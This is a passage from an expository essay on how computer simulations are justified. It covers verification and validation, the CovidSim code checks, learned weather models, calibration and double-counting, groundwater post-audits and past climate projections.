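Knowing why a technique works helps with the second problem. Mass, momentum and energy balance across a shock in a star just as they do in a wind tunnel, so there is a reason to expect artificial viscosity to work in both. An eddy-viscosity formula often contains constants that modellers have fitted to particular flows, so its success in a pipe is much weaker evidence that it will work in a red giant. Winsberg's account is most convincing when there is an explanation of this kind for a technique's past success. The Stanford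 entry warns about saying that techniques "carry their own credentials", since use alone does not make a technique trustworthy.

### Ruling out errors one at a time

Winsberg's comparison with experiments raises the question of how experimenters justify their own results. The philosopher Allan Franklin had listed several strategies that they use. Parker argued in *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation* (2008) that each has a direct counterpart in simulation. Some examples are:

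| In the laboratory | In simulation |
|---|---|
| Check that the apparatus reproduces a known result | Run the program on a problem with a known solution |
| Repeat the measurement with different apparatus | Solve the same problem with a different program |
| Change something and look for the expected effect | Change an input and see whether the output responds as theory predicts |
| Eliminate every plausible source of error | Rule out coding mistakes, coarse grids, bad inputs and missing physics |

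Franklin called the last strategy the Sherlock Holmes strategy, after the detective's method of eliminating the impossible and accepting what remains. Parker gives it more weight than the others. Even several of the other strategies together may not justify belief in a result, because a program can reproduce a known result and still be wrong about a new case.

The faulty copper-bar program shows how the strategy works. Its answer for the uninsulated bar was only two degrees too low. Refining the grid barely changes the answer, so the grid doesn't explain the gap. A test against a manufactured solution then reveals the coding mistake, and the corrected program's answer is 16 degrees too high. Errors in α and in the thermometer are too small to explain that, so the equations must be leaving something out.

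In a second 2008 paper, Parker borrowed the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. By that standard, Parker thought, too much evaluation of simulations was "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data." She wanted modellers to have a standard list of possible errors and ways of looking for each. Engineers already have much of such a list for numerical errors. A list for the physics is harder to draw up, because ruling out errors one by one finds the real one only if it is on the list, and in an open system nobody can be sure that it is.

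### Simulation at the Large Hadron Collider

The physicists who announced a Higgs-like particle in July 2012 relied on simulation throughout. ATLAS, one of the two Large Hadron Collider experiments that made the announcement, simulates its data in three stages. The first covers the collision of two protons and the immediate decays of its products. The second follows the resulting particles through the detector, and the third converts the energy they deposit into the voltages and currents that the electronics would record. Physicists can then compare simulated signals with real ones.

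Philosophers who studied these simulations found that Winsberg's chain describes the individual stages fairly well, with some changes. For example, theory alone isn't enough for the first stage, because nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach the detector. The programs instead use simplified models with adjustable parameters that physicists fit to data.

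The chain works less well for the simulation as a whole. Its parts draw on different theories, on earlier experiments and on each other, so the philosophers describe a network of models and call the method "messy rather than motley". They find that the simulation's results are justified both by holistic validation, in which physicists compare the whole network's output with data, and by coherence, or how well the models fit together. They think coherence is much stronger in particle physics than in climate science, where models are also heavily entangled, and attribute the difference to the two fields' theories, evidence and history.

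Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Two programs that share an assumption, or that physicists have tuned to the same data, will agree whether or not they are right. Particle physicists can partly guard against this by firing particles of known energy at pieces of a detector, which tests the models of those pieces separately. Climate scientists can study a cloud, but they can't remove a piece of the atmosphere, test it under controlled conditions and put it back.

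### Is any of this new?

Winsberg claimed that simulation needs an epistemology (a theory of how we know things) unfamiliar to most philosophy of science. In 2009 Frigg and Reiss replied in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. Scientists built models from a mixture of theory, data and guesswork long before they had computers. The liquid drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid, contains fudge factors and can be worked out with pencil and paper. Experimenters also study one system as a stand-in for another, as when they use mice to learn about human cancer.

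Frigg and Reiss also point out that a simulation being downward, motley and autonomous is no reason to trust its results. Their counterexample is the real business cycle model in economics, which starts from equilibrium theory, is more than a summary of data and uses many approximations. Such models therefore meet all three conditions, but their results, especially those of the simplest versions, are not generally regarded as reliable. Winsberg told them that he had meant the three features as facts that a future theory of simulation must explain. Frigg and Reiss accept that, but say the same theory is needed for complex models of every kind.

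Frigg and Reiss concede that adapting equations for a computer can change their mathematical character so much that it is unclear how the results keep the credibility of the original theory. They also ask why anyone should believe that a model that works in one domain will work in another, and they call these questions important and novel. They also concede that simulation makes the Duhem problem worse. If a model that people can solve exactly doesn't match the data, its assumptions must be wrong, unless someone made a mistake in the algebra. If a simulation doesn't match, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both.

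Winsberg answered that the features may all be old but that their combination is new. Imbert, in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, discusses what "novel" should mean here and suggests a framework that looks at the consequences of scientific practices, as Alvin Goldman's work on social epistemology does. For someone deciding whether to rely on a simulation, Frigg and Reiss's concessions matter more than whether simulation is called novel. When data are scarce, Winsberg relies on a technique's past success, and whether that is justified depends on the answer to the question Frigg and Reiss asked.

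### Instruments and reliable processes

Claus Beisbart, and separately Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, argued that scientists may rely on simulations without first proving them reliable, somewhat as people rely on their senses or on what others tell them. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado disagree. They say we don't trust someone's arithmetic just because we trust the rules of arithmetic, and a program likewise needs its own evidence. They also see good reason to doubt the starting assumption that complex simulations usually work, because so many combine parts that nobody has used together before.

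*Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado, 2022) concludes that a simulation is best understood as an instrument, more like a telescope than like a model or an experiment. Unlike a model, which can exist on paper, a simulation has to run on a machine. It can also fail to represent its target and still be a simulation, just as a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. On this view, scientists should ask how a simulation's makers tested and calibrated it and under what conditions it fails, as they would for any new device.

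This takes Winsberg's comparison literally and explains why good theory is not enough, but the comparison has a limit. A telescope receives light from the star, so it can reveal something its makers never imagined, whereas the only information a simulation of a red giant receives from the star is the data that the modellers enter. The simulation can still surprise them by showing what their assumptions imply, but running it again won't reveal an important process that those assumptions leave out.

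Juan Durán and Nico Formanek start from the fact that simulations are opaque, meaning that users can't know every step that matters to the result. Even the coarsest copper-bar calculation takes 225 updates, 25 for each of nine temperatures. The finest one in the earlier table takes 15,600, and nobody could follow a climate model step by step. Under Durán and Formanek's view, which they call computational reliabilism, scientists may believe a result without following every step if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Signs of such a process include established testing methods, the skill of the people involved and a good research culture.

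Durán and Formanek's account is close to what users do in practice, since few of them read the code. They also explain more clearly than Winsberg does why a track record should count. But they require each source of reliability to be reliable itself, and they do not say where that chain ends.

Ordinary statistics can estimate an error rate from a sample when errors follow a regular distribution. Symons and Jack Horner had also argued in 2014 that software errors may not, because they may lie on particular paths through the code. A program with 100 independent either-or branches has about 10³⁰ paths, too many to test, and a thousand successes on some paths may be little evidence that the program will work on another. Their argument is too pessimistic for programs whose paths share most of their code, but it does apply to rarely used combinations of options.

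Alvarado adds that users need to know how a device fails as well as how often. The faulty copper-bar program could predict temperatures to within about two degrees for a hundred uninsulated one-metre bars, and the user still couldn't tell from those successes that it fails on a two-metre one. Someone who knew that two errors were cancelling would have expected problems with a different bar.

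## Can programming errors be told apart from errors in the model?

Engineers verify a program before comparing its results with data, so that a coding mistake can't hide a missing physical effect, as it nearly did in the faulty copper-bar program. If a verified program still disagrees with the data, the fault must lie in the equations, the inputs or the measurements. Winsberg doubts that modellers can fully verify the most complex simulations. If he is right, they face the worse form of the Duhem problem that Frigg and Reiss conceded, because they can't rule out the calculation as the cause of a failed prediction.

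### Results sanctioned "all at once"

In *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, Jebeile and Ardourel set out Winsberg's argument. When a model is complex and nonlinear, mathematicians can rarely show that the program's output is close to the exact solution of the model's equations. Modellers therefore defend the equations and the numerical method together. Comparisons with known solutions, other simulations and real data can suggest that the combination works, but not that the program solves the model's equations. Winsberg concludes that simulation results "are sanctioned all at once".

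He also points out that modellers build simulations in cycles, changing the numerical method after seeing how the results compare with data. Claus Beisbart replies that this history doesn't matter if the team can verify the finished version from scratch. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, accepts the reply but notes that it assumes the team can do this, which is the point in dispute.

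The philosopher Johannes Lenhard argues that some validation comes before verification, because a program can't run until its parameters have values, and modellers often tune these by comparing the output with data. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that once the values are fixed, the team can still perform the two checks separately.

That answer works for the copper bar, since a manufactured solution can test the program whatever the value of α. It works less well if a tuned value compensates for some numerical error. Suppose climate modellers adjust a parameter in a cloud formula on a 100-kilometre grid until the rainfall looks right. The value they choose may partly make up for the coarse grid, so a finer grid could make the rainfall worse even though it reduces the numerical error. They would then have to tune the formula again, and their earlier validation would apply to a different model.

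### Morrison's reply and a proposed settlement

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2015 that Winsberg overstates the problem. In her view, numerical methods have sometimes failed but are not inherently unreliable, and engineers have well-developed techniques for finding and measuring particular kinds of error. She concedes that discretisation error is hard to estimate and that the mathematical and empirical checks are not completely independent.

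Kadowaki thinks the dispute mixes up two claims, and rejects both. The first is that modellers can always separate verification from validation. The second is that they must do so for their results to be trustworthy. If the first is false and the second true, nobody can justify the most complex simulations.

The case against the first claim is that testers can check only some of a program's possible runs, and these may not be representative. The runs with known answers are mostly smooth and simple, while a galaxy simulation contains shocks and processes that switch on abruptly. Manufactured solutions provide more runs with known answers, but they have trouble with shocks and abrupt switches.

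Kadowaki disputes the second claim with a survey of six astrophysics codes published between 2000 and 2015. The later codes generally came with many more tests, some of which developers had added after learning of a particular error, such as a failure to mix fluids properly. Kadowaki argues that physical and numerical evidence can support each other in such work. The survey is good evidence of how astrophysicists work but weaker evidence that their results are right, because nobody can watch a galaxy form and compare it with the simulation.

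Jebeile and Ardourel propose that the answer depends on the field. Strict verification is more common where mistakes are dangerous or an authority has to approve the model, and Winsberg's description fits climate science better. Winsberg conceded in 2018 that the engineering scheme more or less applies to some uses, such as simulations of the nuclear stockpile.

They also expect programming errors to become easier to tell apart from model errors as formal methods spread. These methods use logic to prove that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. For example, the tool Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. In a survey of 283 people who work with simulations, 21.2% reported using formal methods for verification, and 35.8% reported using systematic trial and error.

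Neither example shows that a simulation's answers are accurate, because a program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong number. The same problem affects Jebeile and Ardourel's main case study, in which a tool called Alloy checked the grid of triangles in a storm-surge model. Kadowaki objects that a program can still solve the equations inaccurately on a well-formed grid. Kadowaki also objects that it is unclear from the survey what respondents counted as a formal method.

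Pronskikh, in *Computer modeling and simulation*, suggests dividing the work differently. Specialists would verify models of elementary processes, such as the field of a single magnet, and the people who combine these models into a model of a whole particle accelerator would validate the result. This would make it easier to assign blame, but combining the models can also introduce mistakes.

### A proof about a vibrating string

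Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, did prove that a program's answers are accurate. Their program, a few tens of lines of C, can calculate the motion of a string fixed at both ends. It uses the wave equation:

∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x²

Here p is the string's displacement and c is the speed of the wave. The program calculates each new value from the present values and the one before:

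new pᵢ = 2pᵢ − previous pᵢ + a (pᵢ₊₁ − 2pᵢ + pᵢ₋₁), with a = (cΔt/Δx)²

Boldo and colleagues wanted to prove a bound on the total difference between the numbers the program stores and the exact solution. They wrote most of the proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. A small core of Coq does the checking, so a reader can trust the checked part without following it, provided that the core is sound and the theorem states the intended bound.

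They first proved that the numerical scheme is consistent and stable, and that its error therefore shrinks in proportion to Δx² and Δt² if the wave travels less than one grid cell per time step. The Lax theorem would have given them convergence more quickly, but they judged it too hard to prove in Coq, so they proved convergence for this scheme alone.

Round-off error was harder. A simple estimate allows it to double at every step, which would reduce the answer to noise after about fifty steps. In fact the errors largely cancel. Boldo and colleagues proved that after k steps the accumulated error is at most

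78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

After 1,000 steps this is about nine billionths, for a string whose displacement never exceeds 1.

Finally, they had to connect the mathematics to the code. They added comments stating what each part of the program should do, and software turned these into 150 statements to prove, for example that the program never reads outside an array. Automatic provers proved about 90% of the statements about safe running and half of those about correct results. The researchers proved the rest in Coq.

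The final limit on the error has the form

C₁(Δx² + Δt²) + C₂/Δt²

where C₁ and C₂ are known constants. A finer grid with shorter steps reduces the first term and increases the second, so beyond some point refinement makes the guarantee worse. The limit can be far larger than the real error, but it covers every permitted grid and every sufficiently smooth solution, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody tried.

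The proof uses no measurements of a real string, so it is possible in principle to check a simulation program completely separately from its equations. The proof still assumes that a smooth exact solution exists and that the compiler and processor work. One step, which needs advanced algebra, has only a pen-and-paper proof. The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random number generator that has to return a value between 0 and 1. A program that always returned the same number in that range would meet this specification.

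The work took several person-months and more than 16,000 lines of Coq, and Boldo and colleagues could hardly imagine doing the same for the software of a large aircraft. The effort required is less of an obstacle now that AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs. Coq checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it, so there is no need to trust the AI, but someone still has to make sure the specification is right.

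Winsberg's doubts are best supported for chaotic systems, where there may be no useful theorem to prove even if proofs become easier. The argument about round-off depends on the wave equation being linear. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially, so any guaranteed limit on the error of a day-by-day forecast would be too wide to be useful after a few weeks. Climate modellers mostly want long-term averages, for which they would need a different kind of theorem.

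### Nine programs and one set of data

A team that can't prove its program correct can compare it with programs that others have written for the same task. This is rarely possible in science, because scientists tend to share code. But companies that process seismic data for oil exploration keep their programs secret from each other, so several of them independently programmed the same published algorithms.

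Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes a comparison of nine of these packages carried out between 1990 and 1994. Each had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000. All nine received the same recordings and applied the same 14 published algorithms in the same order, and a 46-page document fixed every setting. The researchers compared the results after each step:

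| Stage | Disagreement between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
| Step 4 | About 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | Mostly 30–100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | About 20% |
| When geologists inspect the results | About 100% |

The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start and to only one at the end. Geologists were relying on two or three figures, and Hatton warned that the differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) reports that the industry's quality standards were better than average.

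Differences between computers can't explain most of this disagreement, because a single package run on different machines agreed to four figures. Several times, the researchers told developers about a discrepancy. Each time, the developers found a fault in their code, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Hatton blames software faults for the disagreement as a whole, but these cases don't establish that, because the researchers did not trace every difference. Some may have come from reasonable choices about how to program a formula. For another group of algorithms, whose details varied between companies, the disagreement was two to seven times worse.

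Finding these faults did not require knowing what was under the seabed. This supports the engineers, because it shows that a team can find programming errors without testing the model against real-world data. But the errors were large enough to show that it is risky to blame the equations for a mismatch before checking the code. Agreement between the programs would have been less informative, because independent programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

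### CovidSim

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which used an epidemic model to suggest that up to half a million people in the UK could die of COVID-19 if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. The group did not release the code immediately. When a reworked version called CovidSim came out, software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", as Chawla (2020) reported in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*.

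Stephen Eglen of Cambridge then reran the program for Codecheck, a project that tests whether published computations can be repeated. His output files were identical to Ferguson's, and most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9. This shows that the program produces roughly the published results, but it doesn't verify the program, because a program with a bug will usually give the same wrong answer each time. Eglen didn't review the epidemiology either.

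*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (2020) describes a separate rerun that also reproduced the predictions. The paper found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well with a higher initial R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. This suggests that an input was wrong, but, as with the copper bar's α, a better fit after changing an input doesn't prove that the input caused the mismatch.

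Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, examined the inputs more systematically. They treated uncertain parameters as random variables and ran the model about 6,000 times on a supercomputer (University of Amsterdam, 2020). Of the 940 parameters, 19 mattered most, and the model magnified the uncertainty in these by up to 300%. Three parameters accounted for half of the variation in the results: the disease's latency period, the delay before infected people isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

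The model still described the validation data poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that researchers need to study the model's structure and the scenarios it assumes, as well as measure the uncertainty in its parameters.

These studies separate some sources of error, but they don't separate coding mistakes from errors in the epidemiology. CovidSim simulates individual people and the ways they infect each other, so the model consists largely of rules in the code. If simulated people isolate themselves too early, a tester can't tell whether this is a bug or a bad assumption without a written description of what the programmer intended. Agent-based models like this one also tend to get weaker checks. In the survey that Jebeile and Ardourel cite, 38.7% of them had been checked by visual inspection and only 13.8% by formal verification.

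Stronger tests are possible. If everyone mixes evenly and behaviour never changes, the share of a large population that a major epidemic eventually infects, z, satisfies a standard equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

For an R₀ of 2.4, the main value in Report 9, z is about 88%. A tester could switch off the households, schools and workplaces in an epidemic program and see whether it gives this figure. If it doesn't, the code is wrong, regardless of how real epidemics behave. The test would miss mistakes in the switched-off parts, so the tester would also need small cases with known answers for each of them, or a second program written independently from the same description.

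### Weather models that learn from data

Some newer weather models have no stated equations for the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one operationally since February 2025, alongside its conventional model. This newer model uses a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Repeating this step produces a longer forecast. The network learned to make these predictions mainly from decades of past weather, which meteorologists had reconstructed by combining observations with a conventional model.

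*Empirical agreement in model validation* (Jebeile and Barberousse, 2016) proposes a classification in which statistical models find regularities in data automatically, without relying on theory. A purely learned weather model largely fits this description. Its users can measure how accurate its forecasts are, which meteorologists call "verification" and engineers would call validation. Verification in the engineers' sense, however, requires equations to compare the program with.

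A very small learned model shows what is missing. Suppose somebody records the uninsulated one-metre copper bar every 40 seconds at points 10 centimetres apart, in degrees above the temperature of the blocks. The model predicts each point's next value as a times its present value plus b times the sum of its two neighbours. Because the temperatures always form half a sine wave, every choice with a + 1.902b = 0.939 fits the data perfectly. Two of them are:

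| a | b | One-metre bar after 1,000 s | Two-metre bar after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.939 | 0 | 41 °C | 41 °C |
| 0.178 | 0.4 | 41 °C | 65 °C |

The two-metre bar would really be at 64 °C. The first rule leaves out the neighbours, so it contains no conduction, but it is neither a coding mistake nor a physical assumption anybody chose. Nothing in the training favoured the second rule. Real weather data are far more varied and rule out many such accidents, but nobody can inspect millions of learned numbers to see which remain.

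Developers can still verify part of such a system by checking that the software reads the data correctly and that the same network gives the same forecast on different chips. These checks can find bugs, but they don't show whether the network learned a sensible rule.

Researchers can also test whether the network behaves as atmospheric theory predicts. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, on artificial situations unlike its training data. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts, and when they removed all moisture from the starting conditions, hurricanes did not develop. But Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that very small disturbances grow much too slowly in the same model. If they grew that slowly in the real atmosphere, people could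 forecast the weather much further ahead than they can. So a model can pass several physical tests and still fail another that matters for a different use.

Extreme events are a particular concern. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the weather model FourCastNet after removing all hurricanes of category 3 and above from its training data. Its forecasts of category 5 storms were then too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Experiments like this can show how a model's errors depend on its training data, which is useful when the model has no explicit equations to check for the source of an error.

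Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the standard equations for large-scale air flow on a grid and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. Developers can verify the solver with the usual tests. But they train the network while it is connected to the solver, so it can learn to correct the solver's numerical errors as well as to represent clouds. Lenhard's objection about tuned parameters then applies to every parameter in the network, and a more accurate solver could make the forecasts worse until the developers retrain the network.

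## Does a good match with past data justify trust in a forecast?

People usually run a simulation to learn about conditions that nobody has measured, but they can test it only where measurements exist. Engineers treat a good match as evidence about similar conditions. Oreskes and colleagues give little weight to a match obtained through calibration. The copper-bar program gives their view some support, because even after calibration its prediction for the two-metre bar was 24 degrees too high.

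Calibrated models can still forecast well. Oreskes points out that weather models are highly calibrated, and that forecasters made them accurate for a few days ahead by adjusting them after failed predictions. The US National Weather Service issues about 10 million forecasts a year, which gives forecasters many failures to learn from. Few other models are tested so often, so users of most other models have to rely on backcasts and occasional post-audits. A backcast compares a model's results for a past period with what happened. A post-audit compares a published forecast with what happened, after the forecast period has passed. It is the harder test because the forecasters didn't know the outcome when they made the forecast.

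### Using the same data twice

Calibration can force a model to match past data, so many scientists hold that data used for calibration can't also confirm the model. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, the philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) reject this rule against "double-counting". They assess confirmation by comparing how probable the data are under rival models, and on that approach the same data can properly be used both to calibrate a model and to confirm it.

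Werndl, in *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, compares two simple models, the straight line y = mt and the curve y = nt². Suppose the measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 are 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0, each with an error of about 0.2. The best line has m ≈ 2 and comes within about 0.1 of every point. The best curve has n ≈ 0.73 and misses the first point by almost 1.4. The same three measurements set the value of m and give a strong reason to prefer the line.

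Calibration can also expose a flaw in the copper-bar model if the data are varied enough. The one-metre bar alone can't reveal it, because the modeller can match any reading between 20 and 120 °C by adjusting the diffusivity α. But if the modeller leaves out heat loss and tries to fit both bars, at 41 and 64 °C, the short bar requires an α 59% above the handbook value and the long bar requires an α more than three times that value. No single value fits both, so the calibration data show that the model is missing something.

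A calibrated fit is still usually weaker evidence than an untuned prediction, and Steele and Werndl's approach can explain why. Suppose one model of the one-metre bar uses the handbook α and the textbook heat loss, and predicts 41 °C, give or take about 2 degrees. A second model leaves out heat loss and allows any α, with its predictions spread evenly from 20 to 120 °C. The first gives a 20% chance of a reading within half a degree of 41 °C, and the second gives 1%. After calibration both fit perfectly, but a reading of 41 °C favours the first by 20 to 1 because the second could have matched almost any reading.

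Werndl acknowledges in *Calibration and Confirmation in Geophysical Models* (2016) that the answer also depends on the statistical method. Steele and Werndl show in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (2016) that climate scientists who use classical hypothesis tests already calibrate and confirm with the same data. Cross-validation is closer to the traditional rule. The analyst leaves out some of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores its prediction of the missing part, and repeats this with different parts left out. Each score comes from data that the fit didn't use, although every measurement is eventually used for both fitting and testing. Steele and Werndl therefore call the usual intuitions about fresh data "too crude" in *Model-Selection Theory* (2018).

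The philosopher Mathias Frisch replied to them in 2015 that a successful prediction can still confirm a model more strongly than a fit achieved by tuning. The Bayesian defence is also hard to apply in practice, because to penalise a model for its flexibility, the analyst has to know which parameter values the modellers would have accepted and how plausible each was. Someone who sees only the final version of a climate model, after years of adjustments, can't work this out. Assessing a forecast made before the events doesn't require this knowledge, because the modellers couldn't have adjusted the model to match the outcome.

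Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted in climate science, but they don't attribute this to double-counting, the use of the same data to calibrate and confirm a model. A more serious problem for forecasts is that comparing rival models only ranks the ones somebody has thought of. For example, even if a line does better than a curve on three measurements, the real quantity might level off at time 10, which neither model predicts.

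*Simulation and Calibration* (2022) argues that a calibrated simulation has a different epistemic status from an uncalibrated one, and that its results can be physically meaningful. If so, the two need different comparisons with data. For the copper bar, calibration removes the 16-degree gap that measured the error in the equations, so it is more useful to ask whether the fitted value is plausible and whether the model works on a bar not used in the fit. An α 59% too high for copper is implausible, whereas the conductivities from the Finnish drillholes are plausible because they differ from the laboratory values for a known reason.

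A model's most plausible parameter value can also fit past data poorly. The blog Science of Doom, in *Climate Models, Consensus Myths and Fudge Factors* (2019), describes a study that ran a climate model from 1860 with three values of one cloud parameter. The value that looked most realistic gave the worst match to past temperatures, with a "very unrealistic" 20th century. The researchers suspected that other errors in the model were compensating for a less realistic value. If so, choosing the value with the best fit would hide those errors.

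### What happened to groundwater forecasts

Groundwater models have some of the best-documented post-audits. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, examined a forecast for the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona. In 1968, the hydrologist Anderson had calibrated the model on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict changes in water levels over the next ten years.

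Konikow compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. On average the model overpredicted the fall in water level by 73 feet (22 metres), and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet. The average error arose because the forecast assumed far more pumping than took place. But the largest errors weren't in the places where the pumping assumptions were most wrong. Konikow suggested that the model had other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional or ignoring the sinking of the land.

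The mean square error is 73² + 47², or about 7,500 square feet, and the average bias of 73 feet accounts for about 71% of it. A perfect forecast of total pumping might have removed that bias, but the typical error at a well would still have been about 47 feet.

Nordstrom reports a common rule that a groundwater forecast should cover no more years than the calibration period. The Arizona forecast was well within this limit and still failed, so a long calibration period isn't enough to justify trust in a forecast.

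A forecast can also look right when the model is wrong. The USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes a 1965 model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska that predicted water-level declines for 1982 similar in size to those hydrologists measured. A later audit found that farmers had pumped far more water than the forecast assumed. Given the actual pumping, the model would have predicted much larger declines than occurred. Its storage coefficient, which determines how much water the aquifer releases as the level falls, was apparently too low, and it seems to have underestimated how much of the pumped water came from streams. These errors had roughly cancelled the error in pumping.

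The modellers calibrated their model when there had been little pumping in the basin. According to the USGS, auditors often find that the calibration period was too short to reveal processes that matter only under heavier use. The model then fits the historical record well because those processes have hardly affected the record yet.

The modellers of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota misjudged where the water came from. They predicted that leakage from an aquifer above would supply 98 to 99% of the water pumped, but *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* put the figure at 33%. Sideways flow supplied another 35 to 53%, and the rest came from storage or bedrock. If the model allowed too little sideways flow, better parameter estimates would not have corrected the forecast.

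In 1992 Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits of groundwater models and found that none of the models had forecast correctly. They blamed both mistaken ideas about the aquifers and wrong assumptions about future use. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't establish how often such models fail. Even if the five had been a random sample, which they weren't, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. Oreskes also notes that few models have been checked after the fact.

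A newer audit had a better result. *Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions* (2023) examined a model that engineers had used to design a motorway at Silkeborg, Denmark. The engineers needed to know how much water to pump out to lower the shallow water table during construction, and the audit found that the original predictions were close to what happened. The excavations also let geologists see the ground, so the team built a second model with corrected geology and a third that they also calibrated on the pumping data.

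Calibration left some parameters almost completely unknown. Across the three versions, the 95% range for the conductivity of the glacial clay covered 6 to 35 powers of ten, while the range for the main sand layer covered only a factor of two or three. Many very different models therefore fitted the data. This did little harm, presumably because the amount of water to pump depended mainly on the sand. Such nonuniqueness is a problem only when the models that fit past data give different forecasts.

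Modellers can test whether a model's fit to past data carries over to new conditions without waiting for future data. In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed that they calibrate the model on one kind of period, such as wet years, and test it on another, such as dry years. Failure shows that the fit does not carry over. Passing is better evidence that it does than passing a test on a random half of the data, because both halves would contain the same mix of conditions.

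### Fifty years of climate projections

The record of climate models is much better, at least for global average temperature. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with observations up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

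A climate projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two using radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real world, they calculated

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

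The transient climate response (TCR) is roughly the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, and that doubling adds 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. Dividing warming by forcing and multiplying by 3.7 therefore gives an implied TCR. Suppose a model projects 1 °C of warming from 2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but forcing rises by only 1 watt per square metre and the world warms by 0.5 °C. The projected warming is double the actual warming, but the implied TCR is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the model responded correctly to the forcing it received.

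On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known is the one James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (gases that include CFC refrigerants). Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

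The rise from ten to 14 makes the correction look more helpful than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because some projections improved while others got worse:

| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill after correcting for forcing |
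|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The 1970s models did worse on the corrected test because two of their errors had cancelled in the simple one, much as in Nebraska. Mitchell's projection, for example, passed the simple test but failed the corrected one. The models responded too strongly to forcing because they assumed the atmosphere adjusts to it instantly, when the ocean absorbs heat and delays the warming. Their forcing was also too low because they included only carbon dioxide.

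Replacing projected forcing with observed forcing is a fair correction if the question is how much the world would warm for given emissions, which governments need to know when deciding on emissions. It is less fair when testing the whole forecasting process. The economist McKitrick (2020) explains that projected forcing comes from a submodel that turns emissions into concentrations and concentrations into forcing. The correction therefore removes the effect of scientific mistakes in that submodel as well as wrong guesses about the economy.

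Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right mostly for the right reasons. The early projections provide unusually strong evidence because scientists in 1970 thought the world had been cooling for decades, so nobody could have obtained a warming forecast by tuning a model to the recent trend. The later projections are less impressive in this respect, because by about 1990 anyone could have done fairly well by extending the trend. Current models are also far more complex than those in the study, so the older models' record supports them only to the extent that it comes from physics they share.

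### The models that warm too fast

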